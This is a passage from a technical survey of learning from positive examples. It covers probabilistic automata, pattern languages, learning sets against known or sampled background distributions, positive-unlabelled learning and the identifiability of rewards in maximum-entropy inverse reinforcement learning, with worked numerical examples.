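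State merging fails on this source because the two tracks are almost indistinguishable at first. If the first position is relevant, the automaton may be on either track after one digit, with 98 coin tosses left. Any particular ending then has probability 0.9/2⁹⁸ from one track and 0.1/2⁹⁸ from the other, so μ is at most 0.8/2⁹⁸. Clark and Thollard's bound grows with 1/μ², which here exceeds 2¹⁹⁶, so it allows too many examples to conflict with the hardness result.

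Noisy parity remains a standard basis for hardness results. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) states that its algorithm cannot be made significantly faster without a breakthrough on noisy parity. According to *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025), Borja Balle and colleagues showed in work published in 2013 that the complexity of learning PDFAs must depend polynomially on 1/μ.

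The result for noisy parity, however, concerns learning probabilities. Every string of 100 digits can occur, so a learner that only had to identify the permitted strings could correctly guess that all of these are permitted. Clark and Thollard cite the result as one reason to think a parameter such as μ is unavoidable, but it does not by itself show that a learner of permitted strings needs one. Their 2004 article describes the learnability of finite-state languages under limited classes of distributions as an open question.

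### Exact identification from polynomial data

Researchers had earlier studied whether state merging eventually finds the exact automaton. As Clark and Thollard recount, Carrasco and Oncina proposed a proof in 1999 that a learner can identify a PDFA's states and arrows with probability one. In 2000, Colin de la Higuera and Franck Thollard added a proof that the learner can also identify the probabilities of any PDFA whose probabilities are rational.

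Guarantees of exact identification do not limit the amount of data required, and *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata* (2004) proves that no polynomial amount is enough. The problem of telling apart two coins with nearly equal rational biases suggests why. Adding a digit to both denominators makes the fractions only slightly longer to write but can multiply the number of flips needed by 10,000.

The same paper reports that PDFAs become PAC-learnable if error is measured as the largest difference between the true and learned probabilities of any single string. A learner can meet this weak requirement without generalising at all. The lemma behind Clark and Thollard's choice of m₀ shows that the observed frequencies in a large enough sample already meet it, even though they give probability zero to every string not in the sample.

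*Identification with Probability One of Stochastic Deterministic Linear Languages* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2003) extended exact identification of the structure to some languages that no finite automaton can recognise. Each rule in a linear grammar replaces a nonterminal symbol with a string containing at most one nonterminal. For example, if the nonterminal S can be replaced by aSb or by the empty string, the grammar generates any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to store an unlimited count.

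De la Higuera and Oncina define deterministic linear grammars, a subclass of linear grammars in which every language has a small standard grammar. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the sample and, with probability one, eventually finds the right structure from positive examples. They caution that this does not ensure that a sample of polynomial size is enough, and the learner may need exponentially many strings. This makes the result weaker than Clark and Thollard's guarantee for finite automata. In 2003, de la Higuera and Oncina knew of no learning algorithm for stochastic context-free grammars in general, where the right-hand side of a rule may contain several nonterminals.

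### Knowing when to stop

*From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning* (Zeugmann, 2005) describes how a learner can use partial knowledge of the distribution to determine when to stop, which identification in the limit does not require. A stochastic finite learner sets its own sample size, outputs one answer and stops. The answer must be exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ.

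His main example is the pattern languages, which Dana Angluin introduced. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, and its language contains every string that results from replacing each variable with a non-empty string. The pattern axbx, in which x is a variable, generates strings such as aaba, abbb and aabbab. Angluin had already shown that a learner can identify these languages from arbitrary text, so the distribution only helps the learner work quickly and know when to stop.

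Steffen Lange and Rolf Wiehagen's learner keeps a single pattern as its guess. It ignores any example longer than this pattern and replaces the pattern with any shorter example. If the two have the same length, it compares them position by position, keeps the letters that agree and puts a variable where they differ. It uses the same variable wherever the same pair of symbols recurs. For example, it combines aaba and abbb into axbx. The learner never has to test whether a string belongs to a pattern's language, which is an NP-complete problem.

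It converges once it has seen enough of the shortest strings in the language, those in which a single letter replaces each variable. Let α now be the probability that the string replacing a variable has length one, and let β be the probability that two such single letters are the same. If the source chooses the replacement for each variable independently from the same distribution, and the pattern has k variables, a shortest string appears with probability αᵏ. The average number of examples needed is then at most

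(1/αᵏ) × ((2 ln k + 3)/ln(1/β) + 2).

To decide when to stop, the learner needs only a lower bound on α and an upper bound on β. The number of variables, k, is unknown, but it cannot exceed the length of the target pattern, and the learner's current guess is never shorter than the target, so the learner can use the length of its guess in place of k. It then multiplies the result by 2⌈log₂(1/δ)⌉ to reach the required confidence.

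The chance that a learner has not converged falls exponentially with the number of examples if the learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it and the order of the examples does not affect the result. Suppose the learner converges within M examples at least half the time. Each new block of M examples then has at least an even chance of being enough on its own, so the chance that t blocks all fail is at most 1 in 2ᵗ. The smallest such M is at most twice the average number of examples needed, so the chance of not converging within 2t times that average is also at most 1 in 2ᵗ.

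Suppose that α and β are both 1/2 and that the target is axbx. The learner finds the right pattern after six examples on average. To reach 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 2,300, because it must allow for the possibility that each of the four symbols is a separate variable. If it were given that there is only one variable, about 180 examples would be enough. The number of examples needed rises exponentially with the number of variables, since the learner must wait for examples in which every variable is replaced by a single letter.

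Zeugmann applies the same method to rules that require some yes-or-no features to have particular values and leave the others free. The learner starts by requiring every feature to match the first example, then drops each requirement that a later example violates. With 1,000 free features, each present independently with probability 1/2, the learner needs at most 13 positive examples on average. If each is present with probability 0.99, the bound rises to 789, because the learner must see each free feature both present and absent. The learner therefore needs limits on this probability to decide when it can stop and treat the features that have never varied as requirements.

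## Learning a set when the background distribution is known or sampled

Horning's learner and the state-merging learners need information about how each candidate language produces its strings. A learner may instead know the background distribution, which describes how common items are in general, whether or not they belong to the target set. The source draws items from this distribution and passes on only those in the target set. The items may be strings, points in space or trajectories.

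### How the background penalises a larger set

Suppose a plant tolerates a range of annual rainfall, and a botanist records the rainfall at ten places where it grows. All ten records are between 200 and 400 mm. Across the region, every amount from 0 to 1,000 mm is equally common. The records fit the hypothesis that the plant tolerates 200 to 400 mm, but they also fit the hypothesis that it tolerates 200 to 600 mm, because nobody has recorded a place where the plant cannot grow.

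The narrow range covers a fifth of the region and the wide one covers two fifths. If the plant's sites are random draws from the places it tolerates, each record has a density of 1/200 per millimetre under the narrow range and 1/400 under the wide one. Ten records are therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely under the narrow range as under the wide one.

Let p(x) be the background density of item x, and let m be the total background probability, or mass, of a candidate set. If the candidate is the true set, each item inside it has density p(x)/m, and items outside it have density zero. When two candidates both contain the whole sample, p(x) cancels from the ratio of their likelihoods, leaving the inverse ratio of their masses raised to the power of the number of examples. If one candidate has twice the mass of the other, each example therefore halves its relative likelihood. A learner that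 knows p can calculate the probability of the sample under every candidate, while a learner that knows only that the distribution is valid cannot.

It takes more records to separate candidates of nearly equal mass. A range of 200 to 410 mm has 1.05 times the mass of the narrow range, so ten records favour the narrow range by a factor of only 1.6, and reaching a factor of 100 takes 95 records. But choosing the wrong range would misclassify only 1 per cent of the region.

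Among the sets that contain the sample, the most likely is always the one with the smallest mass. As with Horning's grammars, the learner would choose a copy of the sample if the class contained one, so the class must be limited. A common measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which its sets can pick out every possible subset. For ranges of rainfall this is two, because no range can contain the driest and wettest of three places without also containing the one between them.

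If the VC dimension is finite and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every set in the class that contains the whole sample also contains nearly all of the target's mass. Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, combine this fact with the smallest-mass rule to limit overgeneralisation without negative examples. Suppose the target has mass 0.2 and the learner's set misses at most 0.01 of it. The learner's set has mass at most 0.2, because the target also contains the sample and the rule would not choose a set with more mass. Its overlap with the target has mass at least 0.19, so at most 0.01 lies outside the target.

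### When the background can be anything

Natarajan (1987), in *On Learning Boolean Functions*, studied learners that know nothing about the background distribution. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes his model and later work on it. The examples still come from the background distribution restricted to the target, and the learner's error is the probability that it misclassifies an item drawn from the full background distribution, whether inside or outside the target. Almost no interesting class is learnable in this model, not even half-planes (the sets of points on one side of a straight line).

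Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, proves that when the learner's answer must be a subset of the target, as in Clark and Thollard's model, a class of sets of binary strings must contain the overlap of any two of its sets that share an item to be learnable. Otherwise, the source could draw only from an overlap that is not in the class. Either set might then be the target, so the answer would have to lie inside both.

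Ranges of rainfall pass this test because the overlap of two ranges is also a range. A learner can return the smallest range that contains the sample, whatever the background distribution. Half-planes fail because two of them usually overlap in a wedge, and no half-plane fits inside a wedge.

Allowing answers of other shapes does not help. Suppose 1,000,001 points lie on a circle and one of them, chosen at random, is forbidden. The forbidden point has half of the background probability, and the other million points share the rest equally. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the rest, so some half-plane contains all the permitted points but not the forbidden one.

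After 1,000 examples, at least 999,000 permitted points have not appeared, and neither has the forbidden one. If the learner permits all the unseen points, it misclassifies the forbidden point, for an error of one half, and if it forbids them all, it misclassifies nearly all the permitted points, for an error of almost one half. Any mixture of the two also has an average error of almost one half, about the same as random guessing.

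A learner that knew the background would know which point had half the probability. If that point were permitted, the chance that ten draws would all miss it would be 1 in 1,024. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of the negative result. For any learner and any sample size, there are a half-plane and a background for which the learner's error exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half, even if the learner knows that half of the background lies inside the target.

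### A uniform background

The simplest assumption is that all items are equally likely. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, consider strings of n binary digits and an unknown rule that permits some of them. The learner sees permitted strings drawn uniformly at random and must produce a program that generates strings from nearly the same distribution.

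They measure error relative to the size of the permitted set. Under the usual measure, which counts mistakes over all 2ⁿ strings, a learner could forbid everything and still have a tiny error if the permitted set were small. A small permitted set also makes the background hard to use, because uniform draws almost never fall inside it. Their algorithm therefore first finds a larger set that contains nearly all the permitted strings but not too many others. Random draws from this set include enough permitted strings for a standard learning method to find the boundary.

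The running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, for rules that permit a binary string when a weighted sum of its digits passes a threshold. These rules are the binary-string counterparts of half-planes. The running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial for rules that permit a string when it matches at least one of a list of partial patterns.

The guarantee is only approximate. The majority rule permits strings with more 1s than 0s, and another threshold rule can differ from it on exactly one string. De and colleagues point out that no learner can efficiently tell the two apart, so knowing the background distribution is not enough to efficiently detect a single rare exception.

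For some other classes, the obstacle is computation. De and colleagues show that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm much faster than exponential can learn to generate the strings permitted by an intersection of two threshold rules, or by a list of conditions on three digits each. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the permitted strings encode signed messages, a learner that could generate new ones could forge signatures. A learner that only had to recognise permitted strings might still succeed.

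### A Gaussian background with unknown parameters

A learner may know only the general form of the background distribution. Suppose men's heights follow a normal distribution, and an army records the heights of only the men it accepts. The density of recorded heights at 180 cm is 0.607 times the density at 170 cm, and the density at 190 cm is 0.223 times the density at 180 cm. The only normal distribution with these ratios has a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so half of all men are shorter than 170 cm. If a large sample includes no men this short, the army is evidently rejecting them.

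The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, and any piece of a parabola determines the rest. The learner can therefore estimate the background from the part it sees and then look for what is missing from the sample. But this inference about short men depends entirely on the assumption that the distribution is normal, since the sample contains no information about how many there are.

Kontonis and colleagues analysed this problem in any number of dimensions. Their learner needs a class of candidate sets with finite VC dimension and a known lower bound on the target's mass, such as 1 per cent. It tries many possible means and covariances (how the coordinates vary together). For each pair, it finds the smallest-mass set that contains the sample. It then tests which combination of Gaussian and set best matches the data.

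The number of examples grows roughly as d²/ε² + V/ε, where d is the number of dimensions and V is the VC dimension. *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (2026) notes that learning the covariance takes at least about d²/ε² examples even when no data are missing, so an unknown set of limited complexity adds only the V/ε term. However, the number of possible Gaussians to search grows exponentially with d², so Kontonis and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for Gaussians whose coordinates vary independently.

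*Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) extended that algorithm to all Gaussians and some other distribution families. It also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces, which are half-planes in any number of dimensions, and for axis-parallel boxes. So half-planes, which no learner can learn under an arbitrary background, can be learned efficiently if the background is Gaussian, even if its mean and covariance are unknown.

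The method fails if the target can be arbitrarily complicated. The army might accept only men whose heights fall within thousands of very narrow bands, with wider bands at greater heights. The accepted men could then look like a random sample from a taller population. A learner would need enough data to detect the gaps between the bands, but the bands can be too narrow for any given sample to reveal the gaps. According to Kontonis and colleagues, Constantinos Daskalakis and others proved in 2018 that no learner can recover the Gaussian when the set may be arbitrarily complex.

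Even simple classes can be computationally hard to learn. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 result for targets that consist of everything outside a union of boxes. For a broad family of algorithms that includes their own, the running time for such targets must grow exponentially with 1/ε.

### Unlabelled samples from the background

If the learner has no formula for the background, a sample from it may be enough. The learner has positive examples and a separate collection of unlabelled items, which may lie inside or outside the target. The botanist could measure the rainfall at 1,000 random places without checking whether the plant could grow there. About 200 of them would get between 200 and 400 mm and about 400 would get between 200 and 600 mm, so the wider range has roughly twice the mass of the narrower one, as before.

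François Denis introduced this approach in 1998. According to Lee and colleagues, he showed that any class learnable in Valiant's sense from correctly labelled examples is also learnable from positive and unlabelled examples.

One method is to treat every unlabelled item as negative, although some of these labels will be wrong. Suppose the learner mixes equal numbers of positive and unlabelled examples and the target has mass m. Every item outside the target then has a negative label. Inside the target, unlabelled examples have the background density p(x) and positive examples have density p(x)/m, so a fraction 1/(1 + m) of the labels are positive, which is more than half whenever m is less than one. The target is therefore the set that agrees with the most labels. For the plant, with m = 0.2, five sixths of the labels inside the target are positive.

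More positive examples cannot make up for a shortage of unlabelled ones, because positive examples give no information about how much of the background lies outside the target. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that, in the settings it analyses, the learner needs a minimum number of each kind of example, however many it has of the other.

### Random selection of positives

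All these methods assume that the labelled positives are a random selection from all the positives. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto made this assumption explicit in 2008 for data such as medical records, in which some patients have a diagnosis and the rest may or may not have the disease. Every patient with the disease must have the same probability c of having a diagnosis, whatever their other characteristics. The probability that a patient with characteristics x has a diagnosis is then

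Pr(diagnosed | x) = c × Pr(disease | x).

If every patient with the disease has the same probability c of being diagnosed, a program trained to predict who has a diagnosis will rank patients correctly by their probability of having the disease. Dividing the program's predicted probability of diagnosis by c gives the probability of disease. If doctors diagnose severe cases more often than mild ones, c varies from patient to patient and even the ranking may be wrong.

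Random selection does not by itself determine c or the share of people with the disease. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a diagnosis. Of these 100, 80 have a cough, and 500 of the 1,000 patients have one. The records are compatible with all of these possibilities:

| Patients with the disease | Share of them diagnosed (c) | Cough rate among patients without the disease | Chance that a patient with a cough has the disease |
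|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 47% | 16% |
| 250 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 500 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 625 | 16% | 0% | 100% |

More patients would not help, because each row predicts the same records. The learner can always assume that fewer people have the disease and that people without it more closely resemble those who have it. It can rule out only disease rates above 62.5 per cent, which would require more patients with coughs than there are.

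The learner can estimate c if some recognisable group is known to contain only people with the disease. The estimate is the proportion of that group with a diagnosis. If everyone with a cough has the disease, for example, and 80 of 500 patients with a cough have a diagnosis, the estimate of c is 16 per cent. Elkan and Noto's estimate of c relies on a stronger condition, that a patient's characteristics determine whether they have the disease.

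The rainfall problem satisfies this condition by definition, because the amount of rain determines whether a place is in the target. Once the learner has found the target, it can estimate the share of positives by counting the unlabelled places inside the target.

### Unlabelled samples from a different population

Unlabelled data often come from a somewhat different population. Lee and colleagues give the example of genes that cause a disease: specialised studies supply the positive examples, but the unlabelled ones may come from all known genes. They call the distribution of the available unlabelled data the reference distribution, D, and the true background D\*. Their condition is that, for every set of items A,

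D\*(A) ≤ D(A)^(1/q) / σ,

where σ and q are known constants, with σ above zero and at most one, and q at least one. If half of the unlabelled data come from the true background and the other half from anywhere else, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. A group that makes up 10 per cent of the true background must then make up at least 5 per cent of the reference. Like Kapur and Bilardi's lower bounds on string probabilities, the condition ensures that items which matter are not too rare for their absence to count.

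Under this condition, a learner can learn every class with finite VC dimension, including half-planes. But choosing the set that contains all the positives and the fewest unlabelled examples may no longer work. Suppose that rainfall in the botanist's region never exceeds 400 mm and the plant needs at least 100 mm. The unlabelled data come from a national survey of 100 places:

- 10 places have less than 100 mm.
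- 30 places have between 100 and 400 mm.
- 60 places have more than 400 mm.

If the learner considers only rules of the form "at least" or "at most" some amount, it chooses "at most 400 mm", because this rule fits all the plant's sites and contains only 40 of these places. The correct rule, "at least 100 mm", contains 90. The chosen rule excludes wet places that do not exist in the region and permits dry places where the plant cannot grow.

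Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the procedure. The learner discards the 60 places that its first rule excluded and finds the best rule for the remaining 40. It chooses "at least 100 mm", which contains only 30 of them. It then combines the two rules to get "between 100 and 400 mm", which is correct for every place in the region. In general, the learner needs about 1/ε rounds. The combined rule may not belong to the original class, and Lee and colleagues prove that no learner restricted to that class can always succeed.

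This result concerns the amount of data needed, and the computation may still be slow. Lee and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, provided the target's mass exceeds a known minimum. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) adds an efficient algorithm for unions of intervals.

The reference may contain irrelevant items, but it must not omit a substantial part of the true background. Suppose the botanist's region includes salt marshes, but the national survey omitted them. A hypothesis that the plant grows in every marsh would then contain no more unlabelled places than one that excludes all marshes, so the learner would have no evidence against the larger set, however many places the survey covered.

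## What maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers from demonstrations

A learner watching an expert needs to know how often the expert would take each trajectory if a given reward were the true one. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. The learner can then reject rewards that are consistent with any behaviour, but it still can't distinguish between some different rewards because they predict exactly the same demonstrations.

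The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a cart's position in a warehouse, and chooses an action, such as a left turn. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The learner is given the states, actions and transition probabilities, but not the reward.

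### The reward of zero

The simplest assumption about an expert is that its policy earns the highest expected total reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards that satisfy this assumption for a given policy. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. No demonstration can contradict this reward, just as no string of a's and b's can contradict ALL, the grammar for every such string. In his lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Martin attributes the problem to having only positive examples.

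Excluding constant rewards does not help much. A reward of one millionth for each action the expert took, and zero for all others, makes the expert's behaviour the only optimal one. But it only copies the demonstrations, like a grammar that lists the sample. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Ng and Russell's method picks the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This rule chooses between rewards that fit the data equally well.

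Assuming that experts always choose optimally also wastes information when their choices vary. If a worker takes route A nine times and route B once, a learner that assumes every choice was optimal must conclude that the two routes are equally good. It would conclude the same from five trips on each.

### A probability for every trajectory

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that experts usually take good trajectories but sometimes take worse ones. They describe a trajectory τ by its feature counts f(τ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The trajectory's total reward is the weighted sum θ·f(τ), and the learner has to find the weights θ.

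Ziebart and colleagues build on a method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that searches for behaviour with the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories may have these averages. For example, suppose half of a worker's trips pass the loading bay and half use the ramp. Half the trips might do both and the other half neither, or each of the four combinations might account for a quarter of the trips. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one. If there is one route for each combination, each route gets a probability of one quarter.

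When actions have predictable results, the distribution with the highest entropy always has the form

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where the partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all available trajectories τ′. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e, or about 2.72, times as likely.

The log-likelihood of m demonstrations is therefore

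L(θ) = Σ θ·f(τᵢ) − m log Z(θ).

To find the best weights, the learner calculates how L changes as each weight changes. The derivative of log Z is the average feature count that the model predicts, because each trajectory contributes its own count in proportion to its probability. Dividing by m gives the gradient per demonstration:

average observed feature counts − average predicted feature counts.

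If the expert uses motorways more than the current weights predict, the learner raises the weight on motorways. In a deterministic environment, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations has no local peaks lower than its highest value, so a learner that keeps following the gradient approaches that value. At a maximum, the observed and predicted counts are equal.

A policy that matches the expert's average feature counts performs as well as the expert in the same environment, even if the learned reward weights are wrong. Total reward is a weighted sum of the feature counts, so two policies with the same average counts earn the same average reward under any weights.

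The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the average feature counts depends only weakly on the number of features. If each count lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound shows that about 1,680 demonstrations are enough to estimate all the averages for 22 features to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence. For 22,000 features, about 3,060 are enough.

### Ten trips along the same route

Suppose a worker can take route A or route B and takes A on all ten trips. If both routes have zero reward, the probability of choosing A on each trip is 1/2. If A's reward is higher by 2, that probability is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.881, which makes the ten trips about 288 times as likely as under zero reward.

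| Reward advantage of A | Probability of choosing A | Likelihood of ten A's | Observed minus predicted A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.281 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.07 |

Zero reward therefore no longer fits all behavior equally well. If the reward were zero, the worker would probably divide the trips about equally, so ten choices of A are strong evidence against zero reward.

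The last column never reaches zero, so the likelihood keeps rising as A's advantage grows. In the limit, the worker never takes B, as if B were forbidden. A single trip along B would make the estimate finite. With nine trips along A and one along B, the likelihood is highest when A's advantage is ln 9, or about 2.2. Without a trip along B, the learner needs a prior or a penalty on large weights to get a finite estimate. The training method that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

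The partition function also makes untaken routes informative. Suppose there is a third route, C, which the worker never takes, while A's reward stays at 2 and B's at 0. Z is 2e² + 1, or 15.8, if C's reward is also 2, but 9.4 if C's reward is 0. The ten trips along A have the same total reward in both cases, but they are about 180 times as likely with the smaller Z. Assigning a high reward to a route that nobody took lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, much as a larger language lowers the probability of each string in the sample.

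This evidence depends on the list of available trajectories. If C had been blocked during all ten trips, it would not belong in Z, and its absence from the demonstrations would not be evidence about its reward.

### Predicting taxi routes

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. With three options at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination. For each action available in a state, the algorithm multiplies the action's exponentiated reward by the partition function of the state it leads to. It then adds up these products, and each action's share of the sum is its probability. A forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the model's predicted feature counts.

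"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests the method on satellite-navigation records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The paper describes the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. After discarding short, circular or noisy trips, it uses a fifth of the remaining trips for training and 7,403 for testing.

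Given the start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route on average. The figure was 72.4 per cent for the fastest route according to road speeds, and 77.7 per cent for the best competing method, which modelled individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues report that their improvements were statistically significant, but the advantage over this competitor was only about one percentage point. The test measured how well the model predicted routes, so it does not show that the weights were the drivers' actual preferences.

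"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared each demonstration with a limited class of reasonably good paths, instead of all possible paths, to save time. The model therefore could not learn from drivers' avoidance of routes outside that class.

Comparing the maximum-entropy model with the competing action model shows how much the interpretation of demonstrations depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose three equally good routes, A, B and C, lead to a destination. Route A separates from the others at the first junction, and B and C divide later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The action model gives 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C, because it divides probability equally at every junction. If the routes are equally good, ten trips along A are about 58 times less likely under the maximum-entropy model than under the action model, so they are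 stronger evidence against equal rewards under the maximum-entropy model.

### When actions have random results

When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions. They describe this as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

The maximum-entropy approximation for random transitions can be badly wrong. Suppose a cart enters the north or south aisle with equal probability, whatever the worker does, and the north aisle's reward is higher by 2. The approximation predicts that 88.1 per cent of trips will go north, but the true figure is 50 per cent. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar counterexample in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. A learner cannot detect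 a preference for one of these states, because the agent has no way to act on it.

Brian Ziebart's later maximum causal entropy model corrects this by giving the agent control over its actions only. The agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its choices. For each state s, the value V(s) and the policy π satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a,

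π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over its possible values. Q measures how good an action is, including its later consequences. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, this gives the same exponential distribution over trajectories as before.

### What the policy leaves undetermined

Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations. If the expert returns to every state again and again, the proportion of times it chooses each action there converges to the policy's probability. Taking logarithms of the last equation and rearranging gives the reward:

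r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows the policy π and the transition probabilities, but not the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy.

To see why, choose any V and use the formula to define r. Then Q(s, a) equals log π(a|s) + V(s). Exponentiating Q and summing over actions gives exp(V(s)), because the policy's probabilities sum to one. V therefore satisfies the equation for the value function. That equation has only one solution when γ is less than one, so V is the value function for r, and the resulting policy is π.

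Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The other 100 unknowns are the values of V, one for each state.

If V is zero everywhere, the reward is log π(a|s), and an agent that cared only about the next step would follow the same policy under it. Every policy therefore has a reward that only restates what the expert does, even though, as Kim and colleagues rightly point out, a constant reward cannot explain every policy under maximum entropy.

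The rewards that produce the same policy differ by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It takes any function φ of the state and adds φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)] to the reward. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions are

φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) + γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂) + …

The shaping terms along a trajectory cancel except for φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In a deterministic environment, shaping therefore multiplies the exponentiated reward of every trajectory from that state by the same factor. It multiplies Z, their sum, by that factor too, so the trajectory probabilities do not change. No number of demonstrations can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, just as no number of strings can distinguish two stochastically equivalent grammars.

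*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general state and action spaces, such as continuous positions and speeds. The learner can identify the reward up to potential shaping and changes to its values in situations that have zero probability under the expert's policy.

The result depends on using entropy because an entropy-maximising agent takes every action with positive probability, which lets the learner compare all the actions in a state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if a different term replaces entropy, potential shaping may not account for all the ambiguity in the reward. With some alternatives, the agent never takes poor actions. The learner can then put an upper limit on the reward of such an action but cannot tell how far below this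 limit the reward lies.

### Scale and randomness

The formulas above assume a fixed amount of randomness in the expert's choices. More generally, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where a larger λ makes choices more random. Multiplying both the reward and λ by five leaves the policy unchanged. If a worker chooses A on 88.1 per cent of trips, A's reward advantage may be 2 with λ = 1, or 10 with λ = 5.

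As Martin notes, a perfectly optimal expert behaves the same way under the rewards R and 5R. Under maximum entropy with λ fixed at 1, an expert choosing between two options picks one with an advantage of 2 under R 88.1 per cent of the time. Under 5R the advantage is 10, and the expert picks that option 99.995 per cent of the time. The learner can use this difference to choose between R and 5R only because it has assumed the value of λ.

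The difference matters if someone changes the reward by a known amount. Suppose rewards are in pounds and the employer offers £3 for each trip along B. If A's original advantage was £2 and λ = 1, the worker would now choose A on 27 per cent of trips. If it was £10 and λ = 5, the worker would still choose A on 80 per cent. Observing the worker's choices after the change would show which description was correct.

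### When the ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together the possible rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity about the true reward is harmless if every reward in its group gives the same answer for the intended use.

Suppose a warehouse has a left door leading to the north aisle and a right door leading to the south aisle. A worker uses the left door on 88 per cent of trips. This may be because there is a reward of 2 for being in the north aisle or for using the left door. All other rewards are zero, and for now there is no discounting. Potential shaping with φ = −2 in the north aisle and zero elsewhere turns the first reward into the second.

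| Situation | Left door, if the worker prefers the north aisle | Left door, if the worker prefers the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 88% | 88% |
| Doors lead to the opposite aisles | 12% | 88% |
| The worker gives the aisle half as much weight | 73% | 88% |
| The shift ends at the door | 50% | 88% |

Either reward is good enough to copy the worker in the original layout, but rearranging the doors makes their predictions opposite. The data were sufficient to determine the policy exactly, but not to determine whether the reward came from the action or from its consequence.

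Another ambiguity arises if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose the left door leads to the north aisle 99 per cent of the time and to the south aisle otherwise. Adding 1 to the reward for arriving in the north aisle and subtracting 99 from the reward for arriving in the south aisle leaves the average reward unchanged, so the worker behaves the same way. If both aisles later become equally likely, the same change lowers the left door's average reward by 49. Skalse and colleagues also note that the rewards of transitions that cannot occur can take any value.

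### Watching the same reward in different environments

Each of the last three rows in the table suggests an observation that would distinguish the two rewards. Let a be the worker's extra reward for using the left door and b the extra reward for being in the north aisle. In the original layout, the worker's choices imply that a + b = 2. If the worker uses the left door on 12 per cent of trips after someone rearranges the doors, then a − b = −2. These equations give a = 0 and b = 2.

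Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can identify the reward, up to a constant, from two experts who share it if their environments have sufficiently different transitions or discounting affects them differently enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if a nontrivial shaping of the true reward in the first environment can give the same result as another in the second.

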